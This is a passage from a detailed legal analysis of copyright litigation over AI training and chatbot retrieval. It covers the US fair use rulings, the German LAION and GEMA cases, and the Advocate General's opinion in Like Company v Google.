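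Chhabria answered that the fourth factor concerns how the copying affects the market, and that a sale lost to a similar book still counts. Courts had rarely needed to consider this because an ordinary copier produces one competing work at a time. He also rejected the comparison with *Sega* and *Connectix*. The companies that won those cases sold competing products that did not draw on the creative parts of what they had copied, whereas a language model writes better because it has trained on good writing.

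The ROSS ruling gives Chhabria's view some support, because the Third Circuit found market harm even though the output did not infringe. But ROSS offered a direct replacement for a single product, so the ruling falls far short of showing that a general chatbot harms every author whose work it trained on.

Proving dilution would also be difficult. Chhabria listed what the authors had left out. They would have to show that Llama itself can write such books, that those books compete with their own, and how many sales they lose. They would also have to compare those losses with what they would lose if developers could train only on other material, since a model trained on out-of-copyright books might flood the market too. This comparison is probably the hardest to make, because nobody sells the model it requires.

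The plaintiffs could have seen the issue coming, because Chhabria asked about it repeatedly at the hearing, as Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) notes. Meta won, so everything he wrote in favour of the theory was unnecessary to the result, and no other judge has to follow it. The same is true of Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren.

### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office published its report on generative AI training about six weeks before these rulings. The report treats each stage as a separate act of copying. A developer makes several copies while building a dataset, by downloading works, moving them between storage systems, changing their format and filtering them, and then makes more during training. Whether each batch stays in memory long enough to count as a copy depends on the hardware and software, but the Office accepted that this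 may hardly matter when the developer has already made so many other copies.

For the Office, whether copying a model's weights can infringe copyright depends on what the model has memorised. If a model closely reproduces a work without the user supplying the text, the weights must contain the work in some form. One image model, given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a near copy of a portrait from its training data. The Office compared such weights to a compressed picture file, which is also a list of numbers. This could affect people who took no part in training, because anyone who downloads the weights copies whatever is in them. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a California judge allowed a claim of that kind to proceed. But if a model has not memorised a substantial part of a work, copying its weights does not infringe the copyright in that work.

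According to the report, retrieval also involves copying, whether the system takes pages from its own database or from the live web. The Office thought retrieval was less likely than training to be transformative, particularly when the system summarises news articles. Judge Cote took a similar view of Meltwater.

The US Copyright Office thought that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). But it accepted market dilution as a form of harm, while acknowledging that no court had yet done so. It also gave more weight to lost licence fees than either California judge did, and considered unlicensed training harder to defend where developers can realistically buy a licence for that kind of work.

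However, the Copyright Office did not want Congress to force owners to license their works. AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policy documents, says the Office preferred to let voluntary markets develop. Where those markets fail, the Office suggested considering extended collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses a whole category of works, including those of owners who haven't joined.

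The report's political standing is weak. The Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office, the day before the report came out, and reportedly dismissed the head of the Office the day after. The government has since taken the developers' side in court.

### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next big ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other plaintiffs include the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. By the time both sides had argued over whether the judge should decide fair use without a trial, the publishers' claims covered over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The judge had not ruled by early November 2026.

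Microsoft's motion covers both books and news articles (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers replied on 23 October that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, and that they never gave the companies an implied licence (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

The US government told the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). OpenAI published extracts from that brief and 19 others on its side, several of which attack the market dilution argument. Rijo points out that OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither party. Wikimedia thinks the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in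 answers probably is not. Its articles are in nearly every training dataset, and it loses readers if chatbots answer from them.

Judge Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, not the California judges. The publishers have a better chance there on licence fees, because Fox won against TVEyes by showing only that it could plausibly have sold the access. But the Second Circuit has held that copyright owners cannot count lost licence fees for transformative uses as market harm. The publishers therefore need to persuade Stein that the use is not transformative, which should be easier for retrieval than for training. Unlike the authors in California, they are also complaining about outputs as well as inputs.

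The other case close to a decision concerns song lyrics. Universal, Concord and other music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in 499 songs by training Claude on the lyrics and through Claude's outputs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic says the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

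Lee has made comments that favour each side. On 21 October she seemed open to fair use for training and for "mash-up" lyrics that Claude puts together (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November a judge dismissed a separate set of claims over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

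As of early November 2026, no American court appeared to have issued a new fair use ruling on generative AI training that year. Motions were due in cases against Suno, Stability AI, Nvidia and the developer of the Mosaic models, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) observed in February that most of these cases had already fallen behind schedule.

### What this means for open web pages

Neither California ruling covers web pages. Alsup did not consider anything that Anthropic might have picked up from blog posts or book reviews. Two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages and gives them away, but the authors' claims concerned only books.

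If a developer crawls a newspaper's free website, Alsup's reasoning on training copies should carry over, provided that the model doesn't repeat the articles to users. His reasoning on scanned books should not, because the developer never bought a copy for the download to replace. So the developer can justify the stored copy only by its use in training, and a permanent archive that staff can use for any project looks uncomfortably like Anthropic's library. The developer could fairly reply that the archive did not cost the newspaper a sale, because the pages were free. But letting people read a page for free isn't the same as letting them keep it, and no judge has yet decided how much the difference matters.

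Pirated material that turns up in a general crawl is probably less of a problem in the US than a deliberate download from LibGen. Alsup distinguished Google's image search because Google had copied some pirated pictures only incidentally while indexing the whole web.

Paywalled articles are different because a developer that gets round a paywall takes something it could have paid for, which is what Alsup objected to in the pirated books. The developer may also face a separate claim for bypassing a technical barrier, and fair use may not be a defence to that claim because it concerns how the company got access. Sookman (2025) reports that Chhabria found Meta's copying to be fair use and therefore dismissed a claim that it had stripped copyright notices from the books, but that claim depended on there being an infringement to hide.

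Under Judge Cote's reasoning in Meltwater, ignoring a robots.txt file should not by itself defeat fair use. It could still count as bad faith, but the Supreme Court and Judge Chhabria have both doubted whether bad faith matters much. Publishers may find the file more useful as evidence that they were offering access on terms and that the developer chose not to ask.

News publishers have the most to gain from the market dilution argument. Chhabria suggested that their market might be especially vulnerable, because readers of a news story mostly care more about a clear account of what happened than about who wrote it. But his test makes this harder to prove, because a model trained on last year's articles can't report this morning's news unless it also retrieves something published today. If a chatbot takes readers away from a newspaper, much of the harm may therefore come from retrieval and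 not from training, and a publisher that wants to stop the training will have to separate the harm caused by each.

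## The LAION and GEMA rulings on datasets and model weights

AI developers in the EU cannot plead fair use, but since 2019 EU law has specifically permitted copying works for automated analysis, which the US statute does not. Two German cases have tested the limits of this permission. In one, a photographer sued a non-profit that had downloaded his picture while building a dataset, and lost. In the other, a music rights society sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could recite song lyrics, and won. Neither ruling was final in early December 2026.

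### What Articles 3 and 4 permit

Directive 2019/790 defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright doesn't protect that information, but software usually has to copy a text before analysing it, and Articles 3 and 4 provide exceptions for that copying.

Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining in scientific research. They may keep the copies securely for further research or to verify their results. Owners cannot opt out or enforce a contract term that forbids the mining.

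Article 4 lets anyone, including commercial companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and copyright owners can opt out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable, and the directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Neither article requires payment. Both permit only copying, so they don't allow an AI service to show protected passages to the public.

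A developer can therefore crawl a newspaper's free pages and train on them without a licence if Article 4 covers training and the publisher hasn't opted out. The limit on how long the developer can keep its copies is vaguer. A developer could argue that it needs its archive for every future model, but on that reading the limit would never take effect.

Germany put Article 3 into section 60d of its Copyright Act and Article 4 into section 44b. The temporary-copy exception is in section 44a.

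### A photograph and its caption

LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, publishes free datasets for AI training. Its LAION-5B dataset contains links to 5.85 billion images on the web, each with a text description, but not the images themselves. To build it, LAION took image links from an existing American dataset, downloaded each image and used software to check whether the description matched. It dropped the mismatches and recorded the links and descriptions of the rest, according to the Federal Court of Justice's account in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

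One of the pictures was by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of it from his agency's website. He sued over the download, and LAION argued in its defence that the temporary-copy exception, the mining exceptions and implied consent applied (Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*).

The Hamburg Regional Court rejected the temporary-copy defence in September 2024. LAION said its software had deleted the files automatically, but it didn't say how long it had kept them, and the parties disagreed about whether it had deleted the file at issue. The court added that the deletion wasn't independent of the user, because LAION had deliberately programmed it.

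That last point is hard to reconcile with the Infopaq ruling, since somebody has to program any automatic deletion. The Hamburg judges may have meant that LAION could change its program whenever it liked, whereas someone reading a web page has little control over the browser's cache. But Infopaq also controlled its own system. The lack of evidence about how long the copies were kept is a much better reason for the result.

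The court also held that the copy wasn't incidental. LAION had deliberately downloaded the image to analyse it, and the court saw the download as a separate step before the analysis. A developer that crawls the web for training data does much the same. Elsewhere in the judgment, though, the court suggested that a crawler that checks websites for opt-outs might make only transient and incidental copies, which the temporary-copy exception would excuse.

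LAION won on the research exception. The court held that building a dataset can be scientific research even if the discoveries come later, and that LAION's purpose wasn't commercial because it gave the dataset away. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, which employed some of its members. He also produced a 2021 chat in which a co-founder allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. German law withdraws the exception if a company has both decisive influence over the research organisation and preferential access to its results, but the court found no decisive influence.

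The ruling covers only LAION's own copies, so AI companies that use its dataset cannot rely on the charity's exception. The dataset contains links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them again under its own exception. For a commercial developer, that is Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out. Article 3 would not have let LAION publish the pictures themselves.

### Is collecting training data mining?

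Kneschke also argued that gathering data for AI isn't data mining. The legal scholar Haimo Schack had argued that the exception lets people extract information hidden in data, whereas AI training uses the creative content itself and leads to competing products. Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober made a similar argument in a study for Initiative Urheberrecht, a group that represents authors and artists. They argued that generative training takes in both a work's meaning and its syntax, the way it expresses that meaning.

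The regional court doubted that anyone could clearly separate hidden information from creative content in a digital file. It also distinguished building the dataset from training a model on it and from using the model to make new pictures. When LAION built the dataset, nobody could know what a later model would produce, so the court did not think the risk of competing pictures made the earlier download unlawful. It noted that even Dornis and Stober accepted that the mining exception might well cover building a dataset.

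On 10 December 2025 Hamburg's appeal court upheld the result and went further, finding that LAION could rely on both mining exceptions (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). According to the Federal Court's summary in CEPIC, the appeal court considered it irrelevant whether later training counts as mining, because comparing a picture with its caption already did. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reads the ruling as confirmation that the general exception extends to training generative models. Its title goes too far, although the judges did point out that the EU's AI Act assumes the exception covers such training.

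### Can a machine read "no bots"?

The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The ban appeared in ordinary English on a usage page, and also in the site's source code.

The regional court had been inclined to accept this as a valid opt-out, though it didn't have to decide. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, including with state-of-the-art technology. The court thought this technology must include AI that understands ordinary language. It found it contradictory to let developers use the exception to build such models but excuse them from using the models to read a ban written that way.

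The appeal court held that software must be able to interpret an opt-out as well as capture its text, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains. The agency's ban didn't mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out that it applied. The court rejected the opt-out because it found that machines could not do this in 2021 (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*). Kneschke argued that somebody could easily have written a suitable tool that year, but he raised this too late.

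Bird & Bird reports that the court split the burden of proof. The developer generally has to show that there was no opt-out, but if there was one, the owner has to show that machines could read it at the time of copying. On this approach, an opt-out in a website's terms of service could have no effect on a copy made in 2021 but be valid against one made in 2026, because chatbots can now read such terms without difficulty. The court did not say when machines became able to do this. It also left open whether a developer has to write its own detection software if no standard tool works.

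Publishers can avoid that risk. By late 2024 *Der Spiegel* was using its robots.txt file to exclude OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers by name, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* had added a tag to its pages designed to reserve mining rights. A robots.txt file that names crawlers covers only the ones the publisher knows about, whereas the tag applies to everyone.

Neither method helps much if the same text is on somebody else's site. The appeal court accepted that Kneschke could rely on his agency's opt-out, so an opt-out by a licensee can protect the author. It didn't have to consider copies that people post without a licence. Dozens of papers may carry a news agency's story, and some may not have opted out, so an agency would be wise to require an opt-out in its contracts.

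The appeal court allowed a further appeal, and Kneschke confirmed that he was bringing one (Preiss, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*, 2025). The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026 (Deutschlandfunk, *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training*, 2026). It is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It could refer the questions to the EU court, which would delay an answer.

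### Nine songs inside a model

GEMA, the German society that collects fees for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The songs include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and a children's Christmas song by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics of all nine were in its training data.

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. They also used custom versions of the chatbot, instructed to act as a lyrics expert, with web search switched off. The answers changed some of the wording, but the lyrics were clearly recognisable. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the model gave the tokens in the memorised passages very high probabilities, often close to 100%.

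OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how easily users can do this, OpenAI set the chatbot thirteen riddles, starting with another word for "without breath", and had it combine the answers into lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The Munich Regional Court thought this demonstration helped GEMA, because GEMA had only had to ask for the lyrics. The court also ruled out coincidence, given their length and complexity.

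In November 2025 LG München I held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that the models themselves contained copies. In German law a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with the help of a device. The court reasoned that the weights fix the lyrics and a prompt makes them perceptible. It didn't matter that the weights hold only probabilities, because EU law covers copies in any form, including an MP3 file, which leaves out part of the original recording.

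OpenAI objected that nobody could point to the part of the model that contained a particular song. The court replied that some JPEG files also scatter their information throughout the file. It considered it enough that the model could generate a recognisable version of the lyrics.

This test makes the ruling narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. The court found copies of nine songs in the model because the chatbot produced them on request. It didn't hold that a model contains everything it was trained on. Most newspaper articles probably leave no recoverable text in a model, though it would be hard for either side to prove whether a particular article did.

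TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* objects to the language of storage. It argues that the model's ability to reproduce the work is what counts, because authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorisation. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the location of the copy has practical consequences. If only the output infringes, the developer can fix the problem with a filter, whereas if the weights infringe, keeping the model on a German server infringes even if the filter never fails. Judge Alsup, by contrast, had found fair use even assuming that Anthropic's weights contained copies. A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court had refused to treat an image model's weights as a copy, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* notes.

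### Why the mining exception didn't save the weights

The Munich judges took the three stages from the Hamburg Regional Court. They accepted that the mining exception covers copies that a developer makes while preparing training data. They treated the lyrics in the weights differently, because those copies remained after the analysis and served no further mining. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy (Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*). The temporary-copy exception would not cover the lyrics either, since the weights last as long as anyone keeps the file.

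The ruling's effect on training that leaves no recoverable text is less clear. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the exception did not apply to training the model itself, and an editorial headnote to the judgment is equally broad. But the judgment distinguishes between copies that serve analysis and copies that remain in the model, as the nine songs did. So it doesn't follow that every working copy falls outside the exception. In a non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar said that Article 4 generally covers training (KIberblick, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026).

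In 2022 GEMA changed its contracts with members so that it could declare opt-outs. Its 2023 terms for online music required licensees to declare them too, and in December 2023 it wrote to OpenAI's parent company to point out the reservation of rights on GEMA's website. On the court's reasoning, GEMA would have won the part of the case about the weights without these steps, because the exception didn't cover memorised copies.

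The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and outputs, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose its related income and pay damages. It held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the outputs because the users' questions had been simple. GEMA lost only its claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personal rights.

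Complying could be difficult. A developer can't delete a song from the weights the way it deletes a file, and according to the judgment, researchers have found no way to completely prevent a model from reproducing its training text. OpenAI could presumably withdraw the models, retrain them without the lyrics or pay GEMA for a licence.

The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*) and was still pending on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the regional court had again largely ruled for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno. It repeated that memorised copies are an end result and not a step towards analysis. It also found that Suno lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed a "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to downloading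 (Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*). A developer that obtains its data that way cannot rely on the Article 4 exception, even if its model memorises nothing.

### A developer that stores and a developer that streams

The 2019 directive kept the temporary-copy exception. Recital 9, in the preamble, says that the exception still applies to mining that involves no copies beyond its scope, and Recital 18 adds that the general mining exception leaves it intact. An owner's opt-out removes a work from the general mining exception in Article 4 but has no effect on the temporary-copy exception in Article 5(1) of the older directive. On the face of it, a developer whose copies all meet the five conditions could train on articles whose publisher has opted out.

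Suppose two developers want to train models on a newspaper's free articles, and the publisher has opted out in robots.txt. Developer A downloads the articles into a dataset, cleans them up and reuses them for each new model. Developer B's software loads each article into memory, converts it into tokens, adjusts the model's weights and overwrites the text, without ever saving the article to disk.

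| Condition | Developer A's stored copy | Developer B's working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Fails, because it stays until someone deletes it | Passes |
| Transient or incidental | Fails for the same reason | Should pass under Infopaq, but the Hamburg Regional Court's reasoning points the other way |
| Integral and essential part of a technological process | Doubtful, because training one model doesn't require an archive for the next | Probably passes |
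| Sole purpose is a lawful use | Doubtful, and fails if staff also use the archive for other things | Disputed, and fails if the weights hold the article |
| No independent economic significance | Doubtful, because A could reuse or sell the dataset | Disputed |

A cannot rely on the temporary-copy exception, and the opt-out prevents it from relying on Article 4, so it needs a licence. A might try to qualify for the exception by programming the dataset to erase itself when training ends. This has some chance of success because Infopaq set no maximum duration for a transient copy. But if A keeps the dataset for months and engineers can copy from it in the meantime, A is unlikely to persuade a court that the copy was transient.

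B has a credible argument. It can keep records of how long each article stays in memory, which LAION failed to provide. The Hamburg court treated downloading as a separate step before the analysis, but B can answer that its crawling and training form one automated process that can't work without loading the text.

The lawful-use condition is harder. The publisher will say that its opt-out makes the training unlawful, but under the Premier League ruling a use can be lawful without the owner's consent. Bonadio's view that training isn't reproduction supports B. The arguments of Schack, Dornis and Stober support the publisher, because if training exploits the way an article is written, the working copies do more than let B gather information.

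Under the Munich ruling, the answer could differ between articles, because B fails for any article that the model can recite. B can't tell in advance which articles these will be. According to the judgment, researchers suspect that repetition is a cause of memorisation, and a news agency story that appears on a thousand sites could pass through B's memory a thousand times. A can compare the files in its dataset and remove the duplicates. To do the same, B would have to keep some kind of numerical fingerprint of each text it has already seen. Streaming without these fingerprints could make memorisation worse.

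B could compare its model to Infopaq's summaries to argue that its copies have no independent economic significance. But each summary was about the article Infopaq had scanned, whereas B's model can earn money from tasks unrelated to the newspaper, which the publisher could call a separate gain. No court in either German case had to decide this point.

B would also have to deal with the three-step test, which has had more force since *Filmspeler*. The Hamburg appeal court held that LAION's copying did not unreasonably harm Kneschke, partly because owners can opt out. If B's argument succeeded, owners would lose that protection, so a court might well find the harm to a publisher that sells licences unreasonable.

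Few developers are likely to work like B. They want to filter text before training on it, shuffle it, restart after a crash and check later what went into a model, all of which are much easier with a stored copy. Even if B won on copyright, the AI Act would still require a provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

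## Like Company v Google on live retrieval of news

A chatbot that looks up the news works a little like the streaming developer, since it can load an article into memory, use it and discard it. But it also gives the user an answer drawn from that article, which may leave them no reason to visit the newspaper's site. A Hungarian publisher sued over such answers in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges had not ruled by early December.

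### An article about dolphins

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. The company's advertising income depends on visitor numbers, according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling*. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó had wanted for more than 20 years to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

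Somebody later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the site's article about this plan in Hungarian. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the answer. Gemini wrote that a special pool for the dolphins, measuring 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, would go up on the Tihany peninsula and hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared the dolphins wouldn't adapt. None of this was in the article. (The figures don't agree with each other either, because a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

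Like Company sued Google in the Budapest Regional Court, alleging that Google trained Gemini on its articles and used them in answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. At the EU court's hearing in March 2026, the company also complained about Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put generated answers into web search (Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*). Google says Gemini merely referred to some of the facts in the articles (heise online's *Text generation*).

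Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, created by Article 15 of the 2019 directive, rather than on copyright in the articles. The right lets publishers established in the EU control whether internet services copy their publications for online use or make them available to the public. It doesn't cover links, single words or "very short extracts", and it lasts only two years after publication. A publisher doesn't have to show that an article is original or that the journalist transferred any rights, so the claim is simpler to bring than a copyright claim. SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* reports that Szpunar said in an earlier case that the aim was to give publishers a fair share of what internet services earn. The UK never adopted this right.

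In April 2025 the Budapest court put four questions to the EU court:

1. Does a chatbot provider make an article available to the public when an answer displays text from it?
2. Does training a language model on articles reproduce them?
3. If so, does the general mining exception in Article 4 permit it?
4. Does the provider reproduce an article when an answer to a user's question contains protected content from it?

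### Why the training questions may go unanswered

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the second and third questions because he considered them hypothetical. The EU court exists to help national courts decide real disputes, and he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton* (2025) had made the same objection soon after the case reached the court, calling the connection between AI training and these facts "spurious at best".

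He also considered that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers. If the judges agree, even a publisher that can prove a developer trained on its articles couldn't use the press publishers' right against the training, and would have to sue for copyright infringement.

Szpunar (2026) still discussed training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, but warned that he might refine some of his views on the hypothetical questions in later cases. He accepted that developers reproduce works to train on them, but thought that Article 4 generally permits this. On that view, developers who respect opt-outs don't need Bonadio's argument that training isn't reproduction.

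Szpunar also concluded that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of Article 4, even though he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists these premises alongside others that favour developers. Szpunar noted that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such, and that licensing works one by one would have considerable transaction costs. Where those costs are high, he thought a tariff might be preferable to individual deals.

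The point about competition is close to Judge Alsup's answer to the authors who sued Anthropic. The EU has one advantage over the US here, because an owner who wants to sell licences can opt out first.

According to KIberblick, Szpunar placed two limits on free training. First, developers must have lawful access, so they may not take text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, or get round technical protection. The word "obviously" seems to leave room for a general crawl that picks up some unauthorised reposts, a situation *Filmspeler* did not address. Second, developers must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that Google offers publishers, as suitable methods. He thought a ban in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Like the Hamburg appeal court, he treated the state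 of the technology as decisive.

An owner also needs to know whether a developer obeyed the opt-out. Szpunar pointed to the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary may show that a developer used Common Crawl, but it probably won't show whether the training data included a particular article about dolphins.

Even if training generally needs no licence, a model that can reproduce a work may still contain an infringing copy. OpenAI lost on this point, among others, in Munich.

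The rule also doesn't help much if EU law does not reach the training. Szpunar considered whether it can protect works against training outside the EU, but as part of the hypothetical questions, so the judges can decide this case without answering that one. Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law generally governs the copying done there, so an owner would struggle to enforce a European opt-out against a developer that copied and trained in California. Retrieval is easier to bring within EU law, even if the provider's servers are elsewhere. Szpunar concluded that Article 15 can govern Gemini's answers without breaching the territorial principle.

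### The copies made to write an answer

In Szpunar's view, retrieving an article to answer a question is an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. He found that retrieval may involve technical copies of articles, meaning the fetch copies and working copies, and that only some of these need permission.

The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, gives two factors: whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing effective technical measures against access or scraping, such as a paywall, and whether its answer only reports the article's facts or reuses its form of expression. Rijo, KIberblick and Schrepel all understand either unlawful access or reuse of expression to be enough for infringement.

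If a chatbot gets round a paywall to read an article and tells the user one fact from it, its provider infringes by making the copy, even though the answer contains nothing that the right protects. If the article is free to read, giving the same answer does not infringe. A publisher that wants to control retrieval therefore has good reason to put its articles behind a paywall, despite losing readers and advertising.

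The temporary-copy exception would produce a similar result. Infopaq's scans could be exempt because they were used to write summaries, which the law did not restrict. A chatbot's working copy also serves an unrestricted use if the chatbot uses it only to report facts. If the answer reproduces the article, the working copy has helped to make an infringing copy, and the "lawful use" condition becomes much harder to meet. Breaking through a paywall also makes that condition harder to meet.

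The exception would also limit how long the provider may keep the copy, although Szpunar's two factors, how the chatbot got the text and what it did with it, don't depend on a time limit. A library of fetched articles kept for a month would last longer than answering one question requires, so the provider would need Article 4 or a licence to cover it.

The EU Meltwater ruling protects the person who reads the answer on a screen much more than it protects the provider. Szpunar's opinion is consistent with this, since he describes the provider's liability, not the user's.

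### When an answer copies the article

The press publishers' right protects the investment that goes into a publication, and Szpunar stressed that it doesn't give publishers a monopoly on the news itself. An answer infringes only if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, and reuses so much of it that the user no longer needs to read the original.

Rijo reports that paraphrasing alone does not make an answer lawful. A chatbot that follows an article sentence by sentence and swaps in synonyms could still infringe. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *Comline*, where the abstracts kept the structure of the original news stories. Bonadio's study, which Google funded, is more favourable to chatbots. He thinks summaries fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase within "very short extracts". In contrast, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues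 that providers may be communicating works to the public when they offer generated outputs through public interfaces. Szpunar takes a middle position, because he requires more than a resemblance but doesn't excuse all rewording.

It is unclear how this test will work in practice, because judges will have to decide whether a hypothetical reader could do without the original, and readers want different things from the same article. A fan of Kozsó might want every word of an interview, while someone planning a holiday might only want to know whether there will be dolphins. Providers also can't check each answer by hand before sending it. KIberblick suggests that providers could limit the length of passages, tell the model not to quote, and compare answers with the source, but Szpunar did not specify which precautions would be enough.

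The test may also be easier for chatbots to satisfy than copyright law. Under Infopaq, an eleven-word extract can infringe copyright even if nobody would treat it as a substitute for the article. A chatbot that quotes two striking sentences and links to the rest might therefore respect the press publishers' right but infringe copyright. Like Company chose not to make a copyright claim, so a ruling in its case wouldn't necessarily protect Google from publishers who do.

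An answer that copies an article once may infringe only the reproduction right. According to Szpunar, the provider generally infringes the right of making available when the article's expression is systematically recognisable, to the same extent, in answers to users' questions about the subject. A publisher would therefore be wise to collect many answers, as GEMA did with song lyrics, rather than rely on one screenshot.

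Google might say that users cause any copying by asking for it. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if this use of articles is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken appropriate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. According to Schrepel, Szpunar thought Google seemed to have taken such measures.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treats the opinion as bad news for the company. That is right about the principle, because Google wanted retrieval to be free. But the evidence so far rather favours Google. Rijo reports that the dolphin answer does not appear to meet Szpunar's test for infringement. The site had no paywall, and the answer was a poor copy of the article because it described a pool that the article never mentioned.

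The inaccuracy therefore helps Google's defence, even though a reader who believed the claim about the pool might well have skipped the article, and the publisher would then have lost the visit. Copyright and the press publishers' right don't protect a site against a chatbot that attributes false claims to it, so a publisher with that complaint would have to rely on another area of law.

### Staying online isn't consent

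Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Szpunar disagreed. According to Schrepel, Szpunar observed that the bots that collect pages for chatbots don't differ fundamentally from those that index pages for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. Blocking them may therefore affect how a publisher's site appears in search results, so a publisher may leave its articles open only because it wants to appear in Google Search.

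Judge Cote rejected a similar argument from Meltwater, mainly because it would have made owners responsible for preventing copying. Szpunar gives a narrower and perhaps stronger reason, which is that even a publisher that knows how to block a crawler may have no reasonable way to refuse one use without losing the other.

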